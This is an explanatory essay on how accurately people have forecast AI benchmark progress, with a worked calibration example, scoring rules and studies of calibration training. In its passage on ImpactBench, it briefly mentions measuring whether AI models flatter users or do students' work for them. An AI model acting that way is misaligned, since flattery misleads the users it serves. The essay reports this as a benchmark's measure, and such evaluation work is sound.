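Two of the benchmarks have a second starting score because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. RE-Bench uses a scale where 0 means the AI did no better than the code it started with and 1 means it matched a strong human solution, rather than percentages.

On the four tests that use percentages, the median forecast was wrong by 10 points on average. Assuming that scores would stay at the later starting values would have given an average error of 30 points. So the respondents as a group foresaw most of the year's progress, even though some changes were very large.

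The forecasts look slightly less accurate now than when Epoch AI first published the results. It originally gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and called the forecast fairly close, but the corrected figure of 72.6% doubles the error to nearly 13 points. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was only 7 points too high, but o3 had already scored 71.7%, which left little room to improve. Respondents expected a gain of about 16 points over o3, and the actual gain was 9.

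### Why the forecasts missed

A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts. Some didn't extrapolate from earlier scores and just wrote that they expected the test to be hard. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish a high score, because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks they overrated this reluctance. It's an easy mistake, because respondents were forecasting the best published score and had to predict both what models could do and what companies would reveal.

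On SWE-bench Verified, people expected fast progress because companies were competing hard on that test and its tasks suited the new reasoning models. Scores on other benchmarks had also risen quickly once they passed the middle of the range. Epoch AI considers these good arguments and is puzzled that scores didn't get closer to 90%. Faulty tasks may have held scores down, since OpenAI's later audit implied a fair maximum of about 84%, but newer models have scored far above that.

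Outdated or mismatched starting scores also caused some errors. AI Digest updated its reference scores several weeks after the survey opened, and some people who gave low forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were reasoning from 55% when o3 had already reached 71.7%. For FrontierMath, the updated reference score came from a different evaluator than the result. OpenAI measured 24% for o3, but Epoch AI, whose runs decided the question, got at most 18.7%, so anyone who started from 24% was about 5 points too high.

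Some people predicted RE-Bench scores that were probably impossible. The benchmark has seven tasks, and the survey page gave an estimated maximum for each:

(1.36 + 2.53 + 1.25 + 1.81 + 2.51 + 1.80 + 1.48) / 7 = 1.82

Some respondents gave forecasts higher than 1.82. They may have disagreed with the estimates, but Epoch AI suspects from their explanations that they hadn't considered a maximum.

The tests also changed or gave incomplete results. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and two other leading models, which were untested, might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so respondents were predicting scores on a test that was not yet in its final form.

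### A good median and good individual forecasts

The median FrontierMath forecast of 40% was almost exactly right, but partly by luck, because it combined forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high. The median of forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it.

A median forecast can be accurate even when most individual forecasts are badly wrong, so the individual forecasts are worth checking separately. Respondents could add an 80% range to each forecast. If they were well calibrated, about 80% of these ranges should have contained the result.

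| Question | Error of the median | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.03 too low | 86.6% |
| FrontierMath | 0.7 points too low | 76.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.1 points too high | 87.0% |
| OSWorld | 12.6 points too low | 85.8% |
| Cybench | 20 points too low | 70.0% |
| AI companies' revenue | $14.4 billion too low | 57.7% |

The average for the five benchmarks is 81%, which is about as good as it could be. The ranges did slightly worse on FrontierMath, where the median was nearly perfect, than on OSWorld, where it was 13 points off. (Epoch AI may have calculated the OSWorld share before it corrected the result.)

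This result is encouraging but limited. Giving a range was optional, and the respondents who gave a usable one, fewer than half, may have been the more careful ones. An average of 81% also doesn't mean each person was calibrated. If four fifths of people gave enormous ranges that always contained the result, and the rest gave tiny ones that never did, the group would still score 80%. Five questions are also too few to judge one person. If the questions are independent, someone whose 80% ranges are perfectly calibrated will still miss at least two of five about a quarter of the time.

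Forecasters looked much worse in a survey of readers by Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), Carlini complains that people hold confident opinions about AI but state them too vaguely to be proved wrong. The survey therefore asked about 30 precise questions. Half asked for the probability of an event, and half asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. Readers could choose to have their results emailed to them every January from 2026 to 2030. But the respondents were clearly overconfident even before any results came in, because their 90% ranges were so narrow that no outcome could fall within most of them.

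To see how this can be known in advance, suppose ten people give 90% ranges for next year's best score on some test:

| Number of people | Their 90% range |
|---|---|
| 4 | 20% to 40% |
| 3 | 45% to 65% |
| 3 | 70% to 90% |

The ranges don't overlap, so the score can fall inside only one of them. If it is 30%, four people will be right. If it is 55% or 80%, three will be right, and if it is 42%, nobody will be. At least six of the ten people will be wrong, when 90% ranges should miss only about one time in ten. We can't tell yet which people are overconfident, and one or two may be well calibrated. But they can't all have a 90% chance of being right, because their chances can't average more than 40%.

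The same ten people could still produce a very accurate median. If each person's best guess is the middle of their range, the median guess is 55%. If the result is also 55%, the median is exactly right, even though seven of the ten were sure the result would be different.

Carlini's respondents may have done worse than AI Digest's because some were forecasting up to five years ahead, which requires much wider ranges. Their questions also covered more than benchmark scores.

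### Earlier forecasts were too low

In 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt began tracking forecasts of several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts expected much less progress than occurred, and so did superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on world politics. The actual scores were at the extreme high end of what they had considered possible. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

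A larger record comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions about threats to humanity, including AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress. These were MATH; MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects; QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long texts; and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025.

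| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Giving 9.3% to something that happens isn't necessarily a mistake, because events with a 9.3% chance should happen about one time in eleven. It looks much worse when four unlikely things all happen. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' chance of seeing all of them would be

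0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about 1 in 32,000. For the experts it would be about 1 in 500. But the outcomes clearly aren't independent, since a general speed-up in AI would raise all four. At the other extreme, if the least likely outcome always brought the other three with it, the chances would be 1 in 43 for superforecasters and 1 in 12 for experts. The truth is somewhere in between. The superforecasters were almost certainly too pessimistic about AI, while the case against the experts is weaker.

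These forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies, so general caution about technology doesn't explain their AI forecasts. They expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 settled questions, so the experts' advantage on AI didn't reflect better forecasting overall.

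Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than a simple formula that continued the existing trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but there was no sign that even the median beat the trend formula. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the formulas did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't occur. Their success therefore doesn't show that a formula is enough to predict AI scores. Assuming no change, for example, would have predicted MATH scores very badly.

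### FrontierMath and the experts

More recent forecasts come from a panel of 339 experts, including leading AI scientists, economists and staff at AI companies. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked these experts and members of the public in mid-2025 to predict the best score on FrontierMath's three easier tiers at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. Each person gave a middle estimate and a high estimate that they thought the score had a 25% chance of exceeding.

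| | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, middle estimate | 27% | 38% | 50% |
| Experts, middle estimate | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| Public, high estimate | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Experts, high estimate | 41.3% | 70% | 93% |

The figures are the medians for each group. The result for 2025 was 40.7%, just within the typical expert's high estimate. By September 2026, the best score had reached 94%, passing the typical expert's high estimate for 2030 more than four years early.

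Experts who gave low forecasts had plausible arguments. Some believed the fastest progress was over, and others pointed to a shortage of good training data for advanced mathematics or doubted that companies cared about the subject. A mathematician doubted that language models would ever be good at complex mathematics, because he or she thought it requires creativity that language patterns can't supply. Experts who gave high forecasts more often pointed to other benchmarks. One noted that scores on the MATH benchmark had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024.

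Some of the rise in FrontierMath scores may come from repairs to faulty problems in its first version. That could make the forecasts look somewhat worse than they were, but it can't explain why the experts' forecasts were too low on so many other measures.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from several groups with 18 months of results. Todd, who writes about AI and careers, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd says that someone who heard a leader predict something within six months, but expected it to take six to 18 months, would have done pretty well. This rule of thumb is based on public statements, which are usually vaguer than survey answers, so the evidence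 for the leaders is weaker than for the other groups. The ranking also doesn't hold on every question. Murphy and colleagues found that superforecasters and experts gave similar forecasts for FrontierMath.

Todd, who also took part in the panel, reports forecasting that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September of that year. Todd calls this forecast more bullish than most, which is odd because the typical expert expected 31% by the end of 2025 and 55% by the end of 2027. The panel's FrontierMath question had no date in 2026, so Todd's forecast may have been for the end of 2025, which would make it 9 points too low instead of 62. Todd's other forecast, 97% in 2030, was far too slow either way.

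On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd again predicted a higher score than most forecasters, 23% by the end of 2026, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd did better on METR's time horizon, measured here at an 80% success rate. Most forecasters expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that length in April. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, which seemed on track in October.

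### Two reasons for guessing too low

Todd gives two main reasons for these errors. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, but the faster trend continued.

The other reason is about how percentages change. Todd hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. The S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses to compare benchmarks shows why. On that curve, the gain in capability needed to go from score *p* to score *q* is

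gain = [ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(p / (1 − p))] / α

where α is the slope of the benchmark. With α set to 1:

| Change in score | Gain in capability |
|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.81 |

Someone who sees a score rise by two points in six months and expects two more in the next six will therefore guess much too low if the model is near the bottom of the curve, and too high if it is near the top, where the curve flattens.

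This explains only part of the surprise on FrontierMath. The best score rose from 19% in April 2025 to 40.7% at the end of the year, a gain of 1.07 on this scale. The same gain over the next eight and a half months would have brought it to about 67% by mid-September 2026. It reached 94%, so either progress sped up further or the repairs to the test raised the score. Todd admits giving too little weight to further acceleration.

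### Forecasts that were too high

Not everyone guessed too low. Forecasts of the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 varied a great deal:

| Forecasters | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| 15 people on Metaculus | 65.7% |
| 353 people in the AI Digest survey | 40% |
| Expert panel | 31% |
| Public | 27% |
| Result | 40.7% |

Metaculus is a website that collects and combines people's forecasts. On its page for *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the crowd forecast a score of 65.7%, with a middle range of 52% to 78.5%, so it gave a score below 52% only a 25% chance. Later, 22 people on Metaculus gave a combined estimate of 42.4%. That is close to the result, but a score is much easier to predict when less of the year remains.

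The expert panel did worse than the AI Digest respondents, even though many of those respondents had made their forecasts about half a year earlier. The panel saw a starting score of 19%, measured by Epoch AI, while many AI Digest respondents had seen OpenAI's figure of 24%. The AI Digest respondents also expected faster progress in general, which happened to be more accurate for 2025. Survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others, but they were not significantly more or less accurate (p = 0.39).

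AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within three years. Two of its creators checked its early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later raised that figure to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but they averaged over categories when averaging over individual predictions would have given them the higher figure of 75% from the start.

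One of the scenario's largest errors was on SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The score rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. AI Digest's respondents also overestimated scores on this benchmark, so the slow progress on it in 2025 surprised even people who were right about other tests.

Correcting for one year's error can cause the opposite error the next year. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey, but writes on Planned Obsolescence that she had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. For the end of 2026, she predicted 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, up from 154, and about 80% on FrontierMath. Claude Fable 5.2 had 174 on the index by November, and FrontierMath scores had passed 90% by September. Epoch AI's updates to the index may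 explain part of the error in her index forecast, but not the error in her FrontierMath forecast.

### Predicting a score and knowing what it means

A forecaster can be wrong about what the next models will score or about what a given score means in practice. Suppose a manager expects a model to score 70% on a test of office work next year, and believes that a model with that score could write the company's reports without help. If the model scores 90%, the manager underestimated the pace of progress. If it scores 70% but every report needs rewriting, the manager predicted the score correctly but was wrong about what a model with that score could do.

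AI Digest's respondents predicted models' test scores fairly accurately, and much better than they predicted AI companies' revenue. The survey asked for the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, calculated from what the companies were earning at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion, so the forecast was too low by nearly half.

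An outdated starting figure also contributed to the low revenue forecast. The survey page put revenue at $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast assumed revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the updated figure. That would still have been far too low, because revenue grew about 4.8 times.

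Some people may also have predicted total revenue for 2025 instead of the annual rate at the end of the year, which is higher when revenue is growing. Epoch AI doubts that this mattered much. Of 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine clearly used the right measure and two clearly used the wrong one. Cotra misread the question and predicted about $17 billion, but she later concluded that her mistake made little difference, because she had just multiplied the starting figure by the growth she expected.

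Lifland and Kokotajlo had expected OpenAI alone to reach $18 billion in revenue, and it reached about $20 billion. Their scenario overestimated progress on benchmarks and slightly underestimated revenue, whereas people usually worry that good scores won't lead to anything useful. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, though, because companies may overestimate how much time the tools they pay for save them, as programmers in METR's early 2025 study did.

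The respondents overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, but only about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a round number. The respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological, chemical or similar weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. A single forecast proves little about their calibration, but their explanations show that they underestimated how much models could help non-experts.

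The largest errors of both kinds were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because he didn't expect FrontierMath scores to rise so quickly. He had also expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new, so he would have been too pessimistic even if he had forecast the scores correctly.

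## What would a calibrated guess require?

Suppose a small firm wants to guess what share of its office tasks a new AI model will complete acceptably. It has recorded how earlier models did, and it knows the new model's score on a benchmark of office work. The firm can turn this information into a percentage and a range in four steps, then check over time whether its ranges are as reliable as it thinks. All the figures about the firm are invented.

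### A question with a checkable answer

"The new model will be good enough for us" is too vague to check. A better guess would give the share of the first 100 tasks reaching the office in January that the manager will accept after the model makes one attempt and someone spends at most five minutes correcting the result.

The firm should write down the tasks, the number of attempts, the judge and the standard before anyone sees the model's work, since a manager who hopes the model will succeed may otherwise accept weaker drafts. Testing the model on the first 100 tasks to arrive also stops staff from choosing only those they expect it to do well.

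### Starting from a record

The previous model completed 55% of the firm's tasks acceptably. When the firm changed models in the past, the share usually moved by less than 10 points, so its first guess for the new model is 55% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The firm therefore expects a result between 45% and 65% with a probability of about two-thirds.

This starting point treats the new model as equally likely to be better or worse than the old one, which is probably too pessimistic. If each earlier upgrade had added about 5 points, the firm should start from 60%.

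A firm without records has to judge the range for itself, and most people make such ranges too narrow. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, describe a technique from a commercial course. A person imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if their judgement is right and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to their stated confidence. Someone who would rather spin the wheel is less sure than they said. For a 90% range, they test each end separately against a wheel that pays 95% of the time, and move that end until they have no preference. The course also tells people to assume their answer is wrong, explain why, and then adjust the range.

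### Adding the published score

The new model scores 85% on the office benchmark. The last five models the firm tried scored 0, 3, 12, 25 and 35 points higher on that benchmark than on the firm's own tasks. The gap averages 15 points, with a standard deviation of about 15, so the published score suggests 70%, give or take 15. (A firm with no gaps of its own could borrow one, such as the 24 points METR measured between automatic checks and maintainers' decisions, but it would need a wider range.)

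The firm now has two guesses, 55% ± 10 and 70% ± 15, and needs to decide how much weight to give each. Let *w* be the weight on its own record:

combined guess = w × 55 + (1 − w) × 70

If the errors in the two guesses are unrelated, the variance of the combined guess is

w² × 10² + (1 − w)² × 15²

The best weight makes this as small as possible. Setting the slope to zero gives 2w × 100 = 2(1 − w) × 225, so w = 225 / 325 = 0.69. The record gets 69% of the weight and the score gets 31%.

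Statisticians call 1/variance the precision of a guess, and the same answer comes from weighting each guess by its precision:

combined guess = (55/10² + 70/15²) / (1/10² + 1/15²) = 59.6%

standard deviation = 1 / √(1/10² + 1/15²) = 8.3 points

In a normal distribution, 90% of results fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average. The firm's 90% interval is therefore 59.6 ± 13.7, or about 46% to 73%.

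The range is narrower than either guess would give alone, which is justified only if the two guesses have independent errors. They might not, because a single change can affect both. For example, if the firm's work has become harder since it compiled its records, both guesses will be too high. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same weighted average has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the score adds almost nothing.

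### Trying twenty tasks

The firm then gives the model 20 recent tasks, and the manager accepts 9 of the results. On its own, this suggests an acceptance rate of 45%, with a standard error of 11 percentage points.

To combine the trial with the earlier estimate, the firm can use a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a share between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, that act like counts of earlier successes and failures. Its average is m = a / (a + b), and its variance is m(1 − m) / (a + b + 1). To match 59.6% with a standard deviation of 8.3 points, the firm needs

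a + b = (0.596 × 0.404) / 0.083² − 1 ≈ 34

which gives about 20 for *a* and 14 for *b*. What the firm knew before the trial was worth about as much as seeing the model try 34 tasks and succeed at 20.

The update is simple addition. If the true share is *p*, the Beta distribution is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, and the chance of 9 successes and 11 failures is proportional to p⁹(1 − p)¹¹. Multiplying them gives another Beta distribution, with 20 + 9 = 29 and 14 + 11 = 25. The new average is 29/54, or about 54%, and the standard deviation is

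√(0.54 × 0.46 / 55) ≈ 7 points

The 90% interval for the model's underlying success rate is now about 43% to 65%. But the firm will check its guess on only 100 tasks, and chance variation in those tasks adds an error of about 5 points. To predict the January result, the firm should widen the interval to about 40% to 68%.

The trial tasks have to resemble the firm's work. If four fifths of the work involves spreadsheets, about 16 of the 20 tasks should as well. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly recommends reweighting public benchmarks to match a user's work.

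The answer also depends on how much the firm trusts the published score:

| Standard deviation of the score-based guess | Weight on the score | Estimate before the trial | 90% interval | Estimate after 9 successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 14% | 57% | 42% to 72% | 52% |
| 15 points | 31% | 60% | 46% to 73% | 54% |
| 10 points | 50% | 63% | 51% to 74% | 57% |
| 5 points | 80% | 67% | 60% to 74% | 64% |

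A firm should enter 5 points only if past scores on this benchmark predicted its own results that closely. In the bottom row, the firm expects 13 or 14 successes in the trial and should see a result as low as 9 only about one time in 20. The formula still gives 64%, but the firm would do better to ask whether it trusted the score too much.

### Scoring yes-or-no guesses

January's result alone can't show whether the firm is calibrated, so it needs a run of guesses and a way to score them.

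For a yes-or-no question, the usual measure is the Brier score. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, a test of AI systems' forecasting, define it as

(f − o)²

where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The firm's final estimate implies about a 70% chance that the manager will accept at least 50 of the 100 tasks. If that happens, the firm scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if not, it scores 0.7² = 0.49. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

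The rule rewards honesty. If a person believes the true chance is *p* but states *f*, the score they should expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports q, their expected Brier score (the squared error of the forecast, where lower is better) is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first part doesn't depend on what they report, and the second is smallest when they report what they believe. If they believe 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while exaggerating to 90% gives 0.25, the same score they would get by reporting 50% with no knowledge of the event.

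Some studies use an older version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) uses this version, so its scores run from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, the older version gives exactly double the newer version's score, so comparing the two by mistake would make a good forecaster look bad.

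### Calibration tables and interval coverage

A calibration table groups forecasts by stated probability and compares each group with what happened. Suppose someone has made 50 forecasts about AI models:

| Stated chance | Forecasts | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 70% | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 90% | 20 | 15 | 75% |

The first two rows look fine, but the last suggests that this person is too confident when nearly sure. Their average Brier score is 0.226, and it would have been only slightly lower, at 0.217, if they had said 75% instead of 90% each time. The Brier score depends on calibration, but also on how hard the questions are and how well the person tells likely events from unlikely ones, so a problem that is clear in the table can be easy to miss in the score.

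Real forecasters also tend to be overconfident when they are most sure. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed nearly 500,000 forecasts of world events by 2,860 people. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% sure and right 63.3% of the time. But forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, and those made with complete certainty came true only 84% of the time.

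For intervals, the check is to count how many contained the result. If someone gives 20 independent intervals and each has a chance *p* of containing the result, the chance of exactly *k* hits is

[20! / (k! (20 − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ

Adding this up gives the chances for a calibrated person and for an overconfident one whose "90%" intervals contain the result only 70% of the time:

| Hits out of 20 | Calibrated (90%) | Overconfident (70%) |
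|---|---|---|
| 17 to 19 | 75% | 11% |
| 15 or fewer | 4% | 76% |
| 13 or fewer | 0.2% | 39% |

Fifteen hits or fewer is therefore a good warning sign of overconfidence. The course that Kelly and Mandel studied teaches that people who get fewer than 14 are probably overconfident, and that calibrated people usually get 17 to 19. The course's lower threshold almost never wrongly flags a calibrated person, but it misses about three fifths of people whose true coverage is 70%.

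Twenty intervals can reveal only large miscalibration. A calibrated person's hit rate has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 20 intervals, and still 3 points over 100. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) notes that it often takes 100 trials or more to estimate how miscalibrated one person is.

Coverage also doesn't measure how wide the intervals are. If two forecasters have the same coverage, the one with narrower intervals is more helpful.

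### Many guesses about one release

A small firm may change models only twice a year, so it would need ten years to collect 20 results. It could speed this up by guessing the new model's scores on 20 benchmarks, but those guesses aren't independent. If the model is much better than expected, most of them will be too low.

Suppose half of the variance in a person's errors comes from how good the model is overall, and the other half is separate for each benchmark. For a calibrated person giving 20 intervals, the chances become:

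| Result | Independent questions | One release, half the error shared |
|---|---|---|
| 15 hits or fewer | 4% | 13% |
| All 20 hits | 12% | 34% |

When guesses are connected, very bad and perfect records both become much more common, so neither means as much. The philosopher Seidenfeld argues that surveys used to draw calibration curves are useless without considering how their questions are connected. For example, a forecaster who was right about 20 scores for one release has mostly shown that they were right about that release. A record that covers several releases from different developers is better, but most of its guesses can still be wrong together if the whole field speeds up in a year.

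### Whether people can learn calibration

The strongest evidence that training helps comes from the tournament that Moore and colleagues studied. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, and to receive an hour of training or none. Trainees learned about probabilities, were encouraged to ask how often similar events had happened before, and were warned about overconfidence. They also took a knowledge test and found out how their confidence compared with their accuracy.

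| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training cut overconfidence by about half among people working alone, but the difference between trained and untrained teams wasn't statistically significant. The forecasters were unusually keen volunteers, most of whom spent several hours a week on their forecasts, and they weren't very overconfident to begin with. Experience was less useful. People with three years of forecasting were no better calibrated than those with one, even though they had received scores throughout.

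Chang and colleagues followed the same series of tournaments for four years and found that training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. But *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), which reanalyzed data on new forecasters from three of the seasons, found that 214 trained people were not statistically significantly more accurate than 199 untrained ones. That sample may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) found that overconfidence fell modestly after less than half an hour of training. In that study, 153 business students each made 52 forecasts about college football.

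Feedback without other training has a mixed record. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) describes two experiments, in which 610 and 871 people judged which of two cities was larger and said how sure they were. Their calibration didn't improve when they learned whether each answer was right, or when they also received a score and a report on their overconfidence.

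Two studies of doctors also had different results on whether feedback improves calibration. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, 125 interns diagnosed chest X-rays. Confidence explained 5% of the variation in accuracy without feedback, 12% when interns had learned which diagnoses were right, and 19% when they had also learned why. This improvement may have come from interns making better diagnoses rather than judging their own accuracy better. *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* found no significant effect of feedback on calibration among 69 residents. On the cases they got right, residents who had received feedback were more underconfident than those who had not.

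Kelly and Mandel's results suggest why the evidence is so uneven. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after the course, using 20 true-or-false questions and 20 questions to answer with 90% confidence intervals. The intervals were far too narrow, containing the right answer only 56% of the time on average across both tests, though the course did improve them. On the true-or-false questions, the analysts were underconfident before the course and more underconfident after it. Improvement on one kind of question was unrelated to improvement on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mostly made people less confident, without making them better at telling when they were right. The study had no untrained comparison group, but practice alone wouldn't easily explain changes that helped on one task and hurt on the other.

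The experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* fits this account. In it, 300 novices judged the probability that images showed cancerous blood cells. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, then worked without it. The first group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. The second saw corrected, more certain probabilities, and the third saw only the AI's yes-or-no answers. Only the first group became better calibrated. Its calibration error fell from 0.063 to about 0.04, where 0 is perfect. Its members gave fewer extreme answers, but they didn't clearly improve more than the other groups at recognising cancerous cells.

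People whose ranges are too narrow, like most of Carlini's survey respondents, should probably widen them, and a short course may help. The same advice could make someone who is already calibrated worse. None of these studies tested guesses about AI, where people have often expected too little progress. A wider range is more likely to include the true result, but correcting that error requires moving the middle of the range up.

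### What publishers could supply

Error ranges for scores would help readers compare models, but they would barely help the firm in the example, because nearly all of its uncertainty is about how the score relates to its work. If the published 85% has a standard error of 2 points, accounting for that error raises the uncertainty in the score-based guess from 15 points to √(15² + 2²) ≈ 15.1.

Results for each kind of task would help more. If reweighting them to match the firm's own work reduced the 15 points to 10, the score should get half the weight, and the standard deviation of the combined guess would fall from 8.3 points to 7.1. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* also recommends that publishers report how widely results vary across tasks, so that readers don't miss a serious weakness when the average is good.

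The settings would show whether the firm can reproduce the test conditions. A full list of results, including the number of versions tested, would let readers correct for selective reporting.

Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card on which evaluators explain:

- what a higher score should mean;
- whether the tasks draw on separate skills;
- which conditions they varied and which they held fixed;
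- whether the conclusions survive under other reasonable theories of capability.

Such a card would help specialists, but most buyers wouldn't read it. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) try to serve both groups. Their benchmark, released in October 2026, measures how models treat people, such as whether they flatter users or do students' work for them. It covers 809 behaviours and ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. An "AI Nutrition Label" gives each model letter grades in plainly worded categories, such as a B for "Avoids Unsafe Advice", and readers can trace a grade back to the measures and conversations behind it.

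Letter grades can also make close scores look further apart. On this benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna gets a B− overall with a score of 0.71, and Claude Sonnet 5 gets a C+ with 0.69. The paper reports error ranges for another close pair, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. Terra leads by 0.2 points on showing helpful behaviour, with a 95% interval from −1.3 to 1.7, so the data don't show which is better on that measure. Its 2.1-point lead on avoiding harmful behaviour is better supported, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.8. These ranges account only for the choice of behaviours to test, not for what might change if someone reran the conversations or the AI judge. The judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

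ImpactBench doesn't measure skill at office work, so its grades wouldn't help the firm guess its 54%, but an office benchmark could use a similar label. The label might show that a model completed 85% of tasks on the first attempt, with a range of 81% to 89%, and give separate figures for spreadsheets, letters and reports. Percentages with ranges would be safer than letter grades, because a tiny difference in score can change a letter grade.

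### When a rough ranking is enough

All this is too much work for someone choosing a chatbot to help with a few emails. How much would they lose by taking the model with the higher score?

Suppose a reader expects model A to beat model B by *μ* points on their own tasks, and their uncertainty about that lead has a standard deviation of *σ*. If they choose A, their average loss compared with always knowing the better model is

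σ × φ(μ/σ) − μ × Φ(−μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left. With *σ* at 10 points:

| Expected lead for A | Chance that B is better | Average loss from choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 38% | 2.7 points |
| 10 points | 16% | 0.8 points |
| 20 points | 2% | 0.1 points |

When the lead is wide, the ranking is almost certainly right and nothing more is needed. When it is narrow, the ranking is often wrong, but the mistake may do little harm. For someone with 20 tasks a month, a loss of 2.7 points means about half a task more fails each month. If each failure wastes ten minutes, that is five minutes a month, and a careful trial would take much longer. A company with 2,000 such tasks would lose about nine hours a month, so half a day of testing could soon save more time than it took. Gans likewise treats checking one's own mix of tasks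 before committing to a system as a decision with costs and benefits, rather than something every organisation should do.

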